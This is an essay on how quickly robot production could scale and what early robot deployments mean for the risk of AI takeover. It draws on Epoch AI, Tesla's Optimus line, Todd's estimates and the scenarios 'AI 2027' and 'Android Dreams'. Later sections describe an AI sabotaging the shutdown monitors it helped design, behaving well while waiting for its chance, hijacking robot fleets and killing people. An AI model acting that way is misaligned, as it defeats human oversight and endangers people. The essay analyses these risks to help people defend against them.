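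However, Epoch AI expects gearbox makers to at least double their output by 2028 and quadruple it by 2030 under current plans, and thinks a surge in demand could raise it 10 to 30 times. Making gearboxes is precise work, but it doesn't require the ultra-clean rooms that chip-making does.

McKinsey's *Turning humanoid supply chain constraints into billion-dollar wins* raises greater concern about other parts. One is the strain-wave gearbox, which fits into tight joints and comes from a small group of manufacturers. Another is the planetary roller screw, which turns a motor's rotation into a strong push. According to McKinsey, suppliers won't invest in large production lines until orders grow, but orders stay small because the parts are expensive. A government or a rich AI could solve this problem by guaranteeing to buy the parts. Money would not solve a shortage of rare-earth magnets as quickly,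 since China does about 90 per cent of the world's magnet processing and refining and has restricted exports. Epoch AI's report does not discuss magnets, so its estimates may be too high for countries that China will not supply.

Epoch AI combined these limits to estimate the yearly rate of robot production the world could reach by the end of 2030 if demand surged at the end of 2027. Building factories would take up much of 2028, leaving about two years of fast growth in humanoid production.

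| Type of robot | Clearly achievable | Plausible | Possible only if things go unusually well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 1.5–3 million | 5–10 million | above 15 million |
| Four-legged robots | 2–5 million | 8–15 million | about 20 million |
| Drones | 100–200 million | 300–500 million | about 1 billion |

The limits on factories and gearboxes bring the estimate considerably below the 10 to 30 million humanoids a year that the wartime comparisons alone suggested. The estimate is still far above ordinary market forecasts, which don't assume a sudden leap in what robots can do. IDC (2026), for example, expects shipments of just over 510,000 humanoids in 2030.

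In Cotra and Lee's debate, Lee allowed 10 to 20 years to get from a working prototype to at least 100 million affordable, repairable robots. For example, if factories were making 5 to 10 million humanoids a year at the end of 2030 and doubled that rate every year, they would build the next 100 million in three to four years, finishing six to seven years after the surge began. Lee's longer estimate is still possible because it includes the time needed to make the robots cheap and easy to repair, qualities that are a given in Epoch's question.

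### Tesla's converted car line

Tesla is now trying to convert car production to robot production, the kind of conversion that fast forecasts rely on. The company took 46 days to remove its Model S and Model X lines in Fremont, according to *Tesla запустила серийное производство человекоподобных роботов Optimus в Калифорнии* (2026). In October 2026 it announced the first production-quality Optimus robots from the new line, which it designed to make up to a million a year. Most of the equipment is in place, but engineers still have to fix problems with about 10,000 components and production details.

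Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, expects to need at least a year, perhaps a little longer, to reach 20,000 robots a week. Tesla has not said how many it has made so far, according to Tesla Mag's *Optimus*. Clearing the building was therefore a small part of the job compared with the slower work of learning to make a new product in large numbers. Epoch's figure of six to ten months for converting a car plant would not cover all of this.

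The target of 20,000 robots a week is just over a million a year, about twice what IDC expects the whole world to ship in 2030. Tesla designs its own gearboxes, so the current gearbox supply may limit it less than other companies, but it has already had trouble getting magnets. Executives have also missed the dates they set for driverless cars, which is another reason to doubt the target.

Tesla is also building the line before it knows how long the robots will last. Musk hopes to solve the remaining problems with design, reliability and service life by the end of 2027, and only then sell robots to outside customers. If he reached both goals on time, Tesla would have made many robots before fixing their known faults, and would have to repair, upgrade or scrap those robots.

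### A million robots a month

In Kokotajlo and colleagues' scenario, factories are making a million robots a month by the end of 2028. That is 12 million a year, or 750 times the number of humanoids made in 2025. This rate is above Epoch's plausible range for humanoids and comes two years earlier.

Epoch projects that about 200,000 humanoids a year will be produced at the end of 2027. Reaching 12 million a year from there would require a 60-fold increase in one year, whereas the fastest wartime case in the table was a 4.65-fold increase. Growth would have to be about 2.7 times as fast as in that case (4.65 to the power of 2.7 is about 60). Kokotajlo and colleagues assume a conversion about five times as fast as the one in the Second World War, so their number is consistent with their assumption. But the assumption is very demanding, because it would mean converting a car plant in five to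 nine weeks instead of six to ten months. If all the robots were humanoids of Epoch's standard design, building them would also require 72 million planetary gearboxes a year, 24 times what the world makes now.

The comparison is not quite fair, because Epoch AI assumes that ordinary human engineers and managers run everything, and it leaves out robots that help to build robots. That omission probably matters less in the first few years. Epoch estimates that the assembly plants for 10 million humanoids a year would take about 40,000 people to build and at most 120,000 to run. Parts suppliers would need many more workers, but a country whose office workers had just lost their jobs to AI could find them, so there would be little labour shortage for early robots to relieve.

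Most of the difference between the two forecasts must come from what superintelligent managers and designers could achieve. They might, for example, design a robot that needs fewer precision gearboxes, or find a faster way to make the gearboxes. Nobody can measure the effect of such improvements in advance. Epoch's numbers are a good estimate of what people could do in a hurry, so they are a reasonable minimum for a scenario with superintelligence in charge.

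The plausibility of the scenario's million robots a month also depends on what counts as a robot. The world already makes more than two million wheeled robots a month, most of them vacuum cleaners. Kokotajlo and colleagues expect the converted factories to make a variety of robots, so they need not all be humanoids. If only one in ten were a humanoid, factories would need to make 1.2 million humanoids a year. That would take 2.4 times the current supply of planetary gearboxes. Epoch considers a larger supply than that clearly achievable by 2030, but the scenario needs the gearboxes two years earlier. A million robots a month is therefore easy to believe if the robots are simple, but very hard to believe if they must be able to replace a repair crew.

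### Todd's billion robots a year

Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, reached a much higher number by a simpler method. The world makes about 90 million cars a year, which weigh about 1,500 kilograms each. Todd, in *How quickly could robots scale up?*, assumes that a humanoid weighs 80 kilograms and that converted car factories would be half as productive by weight:

90 million × 1,500 kg × 0.5 / 80 kg ≈ 840 million robots a year

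He rounds this to a billion and thinks car factories could perhaps reach it in under five years, though he warns that it could take much longer. Growing from 10,000 robots a year to a billion requires nearly 17 doublings, which would take nearly 17 years if output only doubled each year.

Demand at this scale depends on robots being very cheap. Todd assumes the cost falls by 20 per cent each time output doubles, as it did for solar panels. Ten doublings would then reduce the price of a $100,000 robot to about $10,000. If the robot worked day and night for three years, its purchase price would come to about $0.40 an hour. Maintenance at a third of the purchase price each year would roughly double that, and electricity would add about three cents. He expects the AI that controls the robot to cost up to $10 an hour at first, but for that cost to become negligible within six years.

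This method's weakness is that it treats a kilogram of robot like a kilogram of car. Much of a car is pressed sheet metal, while a humanoid is packed with motors, sensors and gearboxes. Epoch estimates that a billion humanoids would need six billion planetary gearboxes a year, 2,000 times current output. In *Once robots can do physical jobs*, an online discussion of the estimate, one reader suggested that a kilogram of humanoid might take twice as much processing as a kilogram of car. Todd agreed he should have included such a factor. He also mentioned a suggestion that the batteries would need ten times the world's current lithium production.

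Another reader guessed that superintelligent AI could bring production to a billion robots a year within about a year. Todd guesses that it could speed up production by a factor of two to ten compared with the past. Car factories show that the world has enough steel, floor space and assembly workers for hundreds of millions of robots. His estimate is best read as an upper limit on how many robots could be assembled. The supply of parts would keep production below that limit for years.

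### Lifetime and availability

The number of robots able to work depends on how many are built, how long they last and how much of the time they are available. If factories made 10 million a year and each lasted five years, the fleet would level off at 50 million. At 95 per cent availability, 47.5 million would be able to work at any moment. If the robots lasted only 18 months and were available 60 per cent of the time, the same factories would sustain a fleet of 15 million, of which nine million would be able to work at any moment.

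Reliability matters even more when robots have to build their own replacements. A simple model, offered only as an illustration, shows how:

growth rate = A × p − 1/L

Here A is availability, L is a robot's average lifetime in years, and p is the number of robots that one working robot can add in a year, along with everything they need, including a share of the factories, mines and power stations. The first term is the robots that the fleet builds, and 1/L is the share that wears out each year. If the growth rate is positive, the doubling time is 0.693 divided by that rate.

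The table assumes that p is 1. This is close to the estimate from Forethought that robots might initially double in about a year.

| Availability (A) | Lifetime (L) | Growth rate per year | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 5 years | +0.75 | Doubles in about 11 months |
| 60% | 5 years | +0.40 | Doubles in about 21 months |
| 95% | 1.5 years | +0.28 | Doubles in about 2 years and 5 months |
| 60% | 1.5 years | −0.07 | Shrinks without outside help |

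Multiplying A, p and L gives the number of robots that one robot adds during its life. In the first row this number is 4.75, so the fleet grows quickly. In the last row it is 0.9, so each generation is smaller than the one before, and the fleet could die out even if an AI ran it perfectly.

Extending robots' average life from 18 months to five years adds 0.47 to the growth rate, but extending it from five years to ten adds only 0.1. An AI that wanted to expand quickly would therefore need its robots to last only a few years, not as long as industrial arms do.

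The most important number is p. If one working robot could add three a year, even the poor robots in the last row would double in about seven months. If it could add only one every four years, the good robots in the first row would take more than 18 years to double. Nobody has measured p, because no group of robots has built new ones without people. The other two numbers are also uncertain for humanoids. Makers rarely publish availability, and the evidence on individual parts doesn't show how long a whole robot would last in continuous work.

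### Repairs, delays and missing parts

The model does not include the work of repairing robots. Suppose a robot breaks down every 100 operating hours and another robot takes four hours to fix it. Repairs then take 4 per cent of the fleet's work, and robots that last five years still double in about a year if p is 1. If they break down every 10 hours, repairs take 40 per cent of the work, availability falls to 71 per cent, and the fleet takes about three years to double. If they break down every four hours, the robots would spend all their working time repairing each other.

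Spare parts are a further cost. A reader of Todd's estimate argued in *Once robots can do physical jobs* that a car driven 20 hours a day would cover about a million miles in three years, 22 times the American average. If a robot's upkeep rose in proportion, maintenance might cost 220 per cent of its price each year instead of 33 per cent. That seems too high, since an owner would replace the robot long before paying so much. Even at that rate, maintenance would come to only about $2.50 an hour for a $10,000 robot, though for a $100,000 robot it would be about $25 an hour, more than an American manual worker earns. Todd conceded that his hardware costs might be wrong by a factor of two.

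New robots also take time to start work. According to the Shanghai Municipal Government, AgiBot's first workstation at one factory took about four months to go live, but the company could copy the setup in one to two weeks. If new machines started working nine months after robots built them, the doubling time in the first row of the table would rise from 11 months to about 18.

A deeper problem with using a single number for p is that a shortage of one essential part or material can stop production. A fleet that can make everything except processors can't add robots once its stock of processors runs out, however quickly it makes arms and legs. An AI could stockpile processors in advance, but the fleet would need to build a working chip industry before they ran out. Magnets and other refined materials could cause the same problem. Kokotajlo and colleagues expect superintelligent AI to find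 new mines, including on the seabed, and to invent better ways of processing ore before human mines become a limit. They may be right, but those mines and refineries would also need machines that could keep running.

Trade with people can hide all of these weaknesses. Kokotajlo and colleagues expect trade to help most at the start, when the robot economy is small and can buy materials or take apart existing equipment. Suppose an AI has a million of the poor robots in the last row of the table. Without human help, the fleet would shrink by about 65,000 robots in the first year. If human factories supplied 200,000 more a year, the fleet would grow quickly, and nobody could tell from the total that the robots were failing to replace themselves. If the AI then killed the people who ran those factories, the fleet would start to shrink.

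## What imperfect early deployments do to the credibility of a scenario

Growth in the number of robots can hide how much they still depend on people. But scenarios differ in what robots would be doing during early deployment, and observers can compare each scenario with what happens.

### Two scenarios and what each predicts

In *AI 2027*, robots hardly matter until AI becomes superintelligent at the end of 2027. A year later, factories are making a million robots a month. *Android Dreams* (2025), a scenario whose author worked on Tesla's Optimus humanoid and at the start-up Dyna Robotics, describes a slower route. Robots spend years in narrow, supervised jobs, and by 2045 AI-controlled robots account for half of world output.

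The companies in *Android Dreams* are invented examples of real types. Waytek, an American start-up, buys cheap Chinese robots, records people teleoperating them, and trains a model to copy the recordings. In 2026 its robots reach 80 per cent of human performance at sorting packages, and it starts charging customers by the hour for robot work. People stay on site to help when a robot gets stuck or breaks down. The robots later reach 95 per cent of human speed, and the company expands into jobs such as folding hotel towels and basic food processing. By 2030 it has more than 100,000 robots at work. It can't grow faster because every new job takes months of data collection, and fitting robots into a customer's operations takes as long as the AI work.

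Another invented company, Noumena, makes humanoids and trains them on video of people working. Each worker needs only two to four $75 cameras, while a teleoperation system costs $40,000. But Noumena has to film people doing each job before its robots can do it. Robots that can start work in an unfamiliar place arrive only in the 2030s, after researchers give AI models long-term memory and find a way to train robots on ordinary video.

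The growth this requires is fast but not extreme. Suppose a million AI-controlled robots are working in 2030 and half of world output would take a billion. The number would then have to double every 18 months until 2045. Waytek's early growth is faster. If it had 100 robots at the end of 2026, its fleet would have to double about every five months to reach 100,000 by the end of 2030. The scenario's production figures are imprecise. A heading for 2027 to 2032 describes companies making humanoids "by the millions", but the text below it has the leading Chinese firm making thousands a week, which is at most a few hundred thousand a year.

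| Period | *AI 2027* | *Android Dreams* |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | Few useful robots | Robots take over a first simple job, with people nearby |
| End of 2028 | Factories make a million robots a month under AI direction | Robots do a few narrow jobs in warehouses, laundries and food processing |
| 2030 | Robots fill the special economic zones, and the AI kills almost everyone | One firm has more than 100,000 supervised robots |
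| 2045 | Machines have long since spread through the solar system | Robots account for half of world output |

The robots of 2026 fit *Android Dreams* well. GXO pays for Agility's humanoids as a service, much as Waytek's customers do, and Figure's robots have sorted packages at close to human speed, though in a livestream and not yet as a business. But clumsy robots in 2026 are hardly evidence against *AI 2027*, which doesn't depend on good ones until 2028. Its earlier predictions are about AI laboratories and offices. In June 2027, OpenBrain's algorithms improve ten times faster with AI's help than they would with people alone, and later that year AI does a quarter of the remote-work jobs that existed in 2024. The scenarios will be much easier to tell apart at the end of 2028, when factories in *AI 2027* are making 12 million robots a year while robots in *Android Dreams* are folding towels.

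*Android Dreams* is a useful comparison only for robots. It predicts superintelligence after 2045 and says the AI probably won't turn on people, because developers train AI on human data and teach it to prioritize humanity. Kokotajlo and colleagues assume that similar training fails. Evidence from package-sorting robots can't settle that disagreement.

### How early robots could make a takeover easier

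The most important lasting result of early deployments would probably be factories. Epoch AI notes that humanoid makers have invested little in automated production lines or efficient supply chains because demand is still too low to require them. Robots that did even a few jobs profitably would create that demand. In *Android Dreams*, growing production in China cuts the price of one kind of precision gearbox from $250 to $100. The scenario assumes that costs fall by 20 per cent each time production doubles, so that price cut would require production to grow about 17-fold.

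Later in the scenario, Chinese companies make millions of humanoids a week. Even two million a week is more than 100 million a year, over eight times the rate in *AI 2027*. A superintelligence that appeared at that point would not have to convert car plants quickly. Slow progress in robots and AI could therefore make a takeover in 2028 less credible and one in 2040 more credible.

Early deployments also put robots in place that a software update could later improve. The maker trains a new control model, which runs on the robots' own computers or in a data centre they connect to. This works only if a robot's cameras, joints and computer suit the new model. Waytek's robots have wheels and simple grippers, so they learn poorly from films of human hands and cannot use the method that makes Noumena's humanoids more capable. A hundred thousand robots with unsuitable hardware might therefore gain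 little from a software breakthrough.

The head start from old robots also shrinks quickly as the workforce an AI needs grows. If production doubles every year and no robots wear out, the robots already built roughly equal the next year's production (1 + 2 + 4 + 8 = 15, followed by 16). An update that made all of them fully capable would immediately give an AI a workforce that would otherwise take a year to build. But if the AI needed ten times as many robots, the old ones would get it there less than two months sooner, because most of the workforce would come from later production. Old robots matter most to an AI that needs only a small workforce or needs one immediately.

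Robots at work also produce training data, including recordings of failures that nobody thought to stage in a laboratory. Epoch AI expects capable humanoids to generate data for their own improvement once many of them are in use. Data from narrow jobs may be worth less. *Android Dreams* estimates that Waytek would need more than ten years and tens of billions of dollars to reach general-purpose robots by its own method, so the breakthrough in the story comes from video.

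Early deployments also complete much of the work of fitting robots into real workplaces before the best AI arrives. In Planned Obsolescence, Cotra writes that if the abilities needed for self-sufficiency take several more years to develop, earlier AI systems will have automated much of the AI industry by then. Companies could quickly put the newest system into the same workflows. A chip factory that already had robots, digital work orders and cameras at every machine would be far easier for an AI to run than one that relied on technicians talking to each other.

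The scenarios differ most on public acceptance. In *AI 2027*, people lose their jobs but AI systems manage the change so well that most are happy to be replaced. In *Android Dreams*, automation has displaced nearly 10 per cent of Americans by the early 2030s, workers refuse to let companies film them, and citizens demand taxes of up to 70 per cent on the profits of automating firms. Automation continues anyway, because the government fears falling behind China. Public support may therefore matter less than whether governments believe they are in a race. Public familiarity with robot factories could still help a rogue AI. Lee has argued that people would notice a rogue AI building factories, but a new robot factory would attract less attention in a country that already had fifty.

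Researchers have also published security flaws in robots already on sale, including some that would let an outsider take control of a machine. Any robot that accepts updates over a network gives its maker a way in, and anyone who breaks into the maker's systems may be able to use it. In *Android Dreams*, China builds secret access into the robots it exports, and American officials realise that millions of them would be a threat to national security. A hijacked fleet today could spy on people or damage equipment, but it could not run a power station, and its owners could unplug the chargers. The danger would grow if robots took over essential repairs and many of them shared the same software.

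### How early robots could make a takeover harder

When robots work for customers, people find out how they fail. Waymo's engineers discovered how badly its cars handled freeway roadworks at a time when human drivers could still take over the journeys. Robots that repaired power stations under supervision would reveal their faults in the same way. Governments could then decide which jobs robots should not do alone, and which spare parts or manual controls to keep, but only if the failures became public. Figure and Agility have published long running times without enough detail to calculate how often their robots break down.

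Poor results could also shrink the industry. Epoch AI notes that American factories greatly increased their output of military vehicles during the Second World War, then cut it sharply as soon as demand disappeared. If companies bought a few hundred thousand humanoids and found them disappointing, gearbox makers might close their new production lines. A later AI would then have fewer robots available and less capacity to build more.

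Human workers who stay on the job are another protection, because a technician who works beside robots can notice a strange order, refuse it, and cut the power. This protection weakens as the robots improve. If robots do 99 per cent of the repairs at a power station, the people who do the rest may no longer know how to keep the station running without them. Officials would then hesitate to shut the robots down, because that might also cut off the electricity.

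Early deployments let engineers test off-switches under real conditions. Switching off a two-legged robot safely means making it sit down first, even if its main software has failed. Stopping a whole fleet raises further problems, such as what a robot should do if it loses its connection and never receives the order. If a stop command worked on 99.9 per cent of a million robots, a thousand would keep going.

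However, a successful test shows only that the switch works when nothing is trying to defeat it. In *AI 2027*, officials agree in August 2027 to set up an emergency shutdown system for data centres. A few months later, Agent-5 sabotages the monitoring system that is supposed to warn them, much of which it designed. Companies would have to test off-switches against skilled attackers, including AI systems, to learn whether they would work in a takeover.

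Years of good behaviour are weak evidence too, because an AI waiting for its chance would behave as well as one that meant no harm. Late in the scenario, public trust grows with every week that passes without AI treachery, but those weeks should change people's minds very little. Evidence about wear is better in this respect, because an AI that is waiting can't keep its robots' gearboxes from wearing out.

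Whether early deployments raise or lower the overall risk depends on how people respond to the warning. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a robot economy has a 30 per cent chance of arriving and, if it arrives, AI has a 20 per cent chance of taking over. The chance of both is 6 per cent. Now suppose successful early robots raise the chance of a robot economy to 50 per cent. If the experience also leads to controls that cut the chance of takeover from 20 to 10 per cent, the chance of both falls to 5 per cent. If the controls cut it only to 15 per cent, the chance of both rises to 7.5 per cent.

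### Whether a sudden advance could skip this stage

People who expect fast progress can reply to anyone who points to today's poor robots that AI could become superintelligent while factories are still full of people. Scott Alexander, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, explains the disagreement in Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027*. Sceptics expect shortages of computing power to slow AI research, and factory construction and regulation to slow automation. If both limits are real, AI will take decades to gradually automate the economy and use the gains to get smarter. *AI 2027* rejects the limit on research, because smarter researchers can get more out of the same computers.

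Such an AI might not need years of practice in warehouses. AI Frontiers' *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* argues that a system that can do every remote job can also operate a robot, because remote jobs such as mechanical engineering and animation already demand spatial reasoning, physical prediction and real-time control. It adds that today's language models can run robot arms, fly drones and program robot dogs. In Planned Obsolescence, Cotra forecasts AI that needs far less training data, which supports the same conclusion.

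The argument is fairly convincing for control but weaker for dependability, because an animator can make a hand grip a bolt convincingly without knowing how much force would strip the thread. Running a robot arm with a language model likewise shows only that the model can do it, not that it does so dependably, and a demonstration video has the same limit. AI Frontiers makes the claim conditional on the AI having machines to operate, and a jump in intelligence doesn't create those machines.

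A sudden advance could therefore skip the years in which robots slowly learn simple jobs. It might speed up building the factories, but it could not skip that step or the work of finding out which parts wear out. In Forethought's account, too, people working under AI direction come before robot factories. Even if robots seemed to appear suddenly, there would be a period of frantic and very visible construction.

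The construction might come too late to warn people who are waiting for robots before they take the danger seriously. In *AI 2027*, December 2027 is probably the last month when people have a plausible chance of staying in control, and the special economic zones open the following year. In *Android Dreams*, however, working robots appear almost 20 years before superintelligence, so people would have plenty of time to react to them.

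### How much a missing sign should change a forecast

An illustrative calculation shows how the possibility of a sudden jump affects the evidence. Suppose a forecaster gives a robot economy a 30 per cent chance of arriving within five years. The sign to watch for is a sharp fall in human help per robot, for example from six minutes an hour to 30 seconds. The forecaster puts the probability of seeing this sign beforehand at 0.8 if a robot economy is on its way and 0.3 if it is not. The forecast and both probabilities are invented.

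Out of 1,000 imagined worlds, 300 are heading for a robot economy within five years, and 240 of those show the sign. Of the other 700, 210 show it too, perhaps because robots have become good at a few simple jobs. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, amounts to counting only the worlds that match what the forecaster sees:

chance if the sign appears = 240 / (240 + 210) ≈ 53%

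chance if it does not appear = 60 / (60 + 490) ≈ 11%

Now suppose that in half of the 300 fast worlds, the robot economy comes from a sudden jump in AI that gives no sign in advance. The sign still appears with probability 0.8 in each of the other 150, so its probability across all the fast worlds falls from 0.8 to 0.4.

| What the forecaster sees (illustrative) | No sudden jump expected | Sudden jump in half of the fast worlds |
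|---|---|---|
| Sharp fall in human help per robot | 53% | 36% |
| No such fall | 11% | 27% |

In the second column, a missing sign lowers the forecast only from 30 to 27 per cent, so people who expect a jump can reasonably keep nearly the same forecast when humanoids drop packages. But the same assumption means that good news about robots should raise their forecast only to 36 per cent. They can't dismiss a poor robot as irrelevant and also treat an impressive one as strong evidence for their view.

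The missing sign also changes which kind of fast world is more likely. At the start, the forecaster gives a 15 per cent chance to a robot economy that develops gradually and 15 per cent to one that follows a jump. Without the sign, the gradual kind falls to about 4 per cent and the jump rises to about 22 per cent. Most of the remaining chance of a robot economy then depends on AI research, so progress there becomes the most important evidence. If AI research also failed to speed up, the forecaster would have little reason to expect a robot economy within five years.

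The result depends heavily on how likely the sign is to appear when no robot economy is coming. A company can reduce human help per robot by choosing easier jobs, without improving the robots. If that were common, the sign might have a probability of 0.6 in worlds with no robot economy coming, and seeing it would raise the forecast from 30 to only 36 per cent, even with no jump expected. Combining several signs can also exaggerate the evidence. Two signs as strong as the one in the original example would raise the forecast to 75 per cent if they were independent. But a move to easier jobs could both reduce the help each robot needs and increase robot sales, so it would be a mistake to count those as independent evidence.

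### The signs Cotra and Lee would watch

Cotra and Lee agree on several signs in their debate but would weigh them differently. Lee calls humanoids a "canary in the coal mine". Progress with specialised machines would not change his mind much, because he expects them to leave the last few per cent of the work to people. But if companies could drop humanoids into a growing share of jobs, he could imagine that share reaching 100 per cent after about a decade.

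Counts of humanoids could have misled people before. Brooks founded Rethink Robotics in 2008 and sold thousands of Baxter and Sawyer robots, which he counts as humanoids. Factories around the world used them, but no robot workforce followed. Today's counts are larger, but few of the robots do ordinary work. The number of humanoids that do paid work and that customers replace when they wear out would be much closer to what Lee has in mind.

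Cotra would give more weight to her proposed map of the work people and machines do in AI production. In the debate with Lee, she asks how automated the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC is today, and how many people could die without affecting the AI systems.

Regular updates to the map would show whether her forecast was on track. If AI systems depended on 20 million people today, in line with her guess of tens of millions, that number would have to halve about every eight months to reach 1,000 in ten years. At one halving every two years, it would take nearly 29 years. The decline need not be steady, and Lee's argument suggests it would slow once only scattered odd jobs remained. If the number fell quickly to a million and then stayed there for years, Lee would have been right about the last few per cent.

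The map would be hard to draw. Clara Collier, who moderated the debate, doubted that anyone could separate the chips and energy that support AI from the rest of the economy. A railway worker might keep open a line that carries chemicals to a chip factory once a week and passengers the rest of the time. The total number of people needed could also rise while automation advanced. If the amount of AI hardware doubled and each unit needed half as many people, the total would stay the same, so the map would also have to show people per unit of computing power.

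The table compares these signs with what is available now.

| Sign | Who would watch it | What is available in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Number of humanoids made | Both | Yearly estimates, about 16,000 for 2025, with differing definitions |
| Quality of robot hands | Cotra | Separate tests, with no common scale over time |
| General-purpose skill | Both | Benchmarks and company demonstrations that are hard to compare |
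| Cost of humanoids | Lee | Some prices, but hardly any figures for cost per hour of useful work |
| Ease of repair | Lee | Almost nothing from manufacturers |
| People that AI production depends on | Cotra | Her guess of tens of millions |

Production is the only one of these signs with a regular series of numbers, which Epoch AI gives for several types of robot. But production could rise for years without robots becoming any more dependable. Epoch has also published questions on the forecasting site Metaculus about where robotics is heading, though the answers are predictions, not measurements.

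People might not notice when machines first become able to manage alone. In Planned Obsolescence, Cotra argues that when AI systems can only just make progress in AI research without people, nobody will hand the research over to them, because they will still do it much better with human help. Similarly, a power station's owner has no reason to send the staff home to see whether robots can cope, so the first robots able to run one might work beside people for years before anyone found out. An owner could test this by having the staff stand aside for a week, ready to step in, and recording each time they had to.

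In Planned Obsolescence, Cotra also suggests watching what AI systems do, as well as what machines can do. An AI that tried to take over soon would have to try to become more self-sufficient, and people could look for signs of that. It might, for example, order generators or spare parts that nobody had asked for, or seek control of a robot maker's update system. Banks, suppliers and robot makers would be well placed to notice these signs, but they would need to know what to look for and have someone to report it to.
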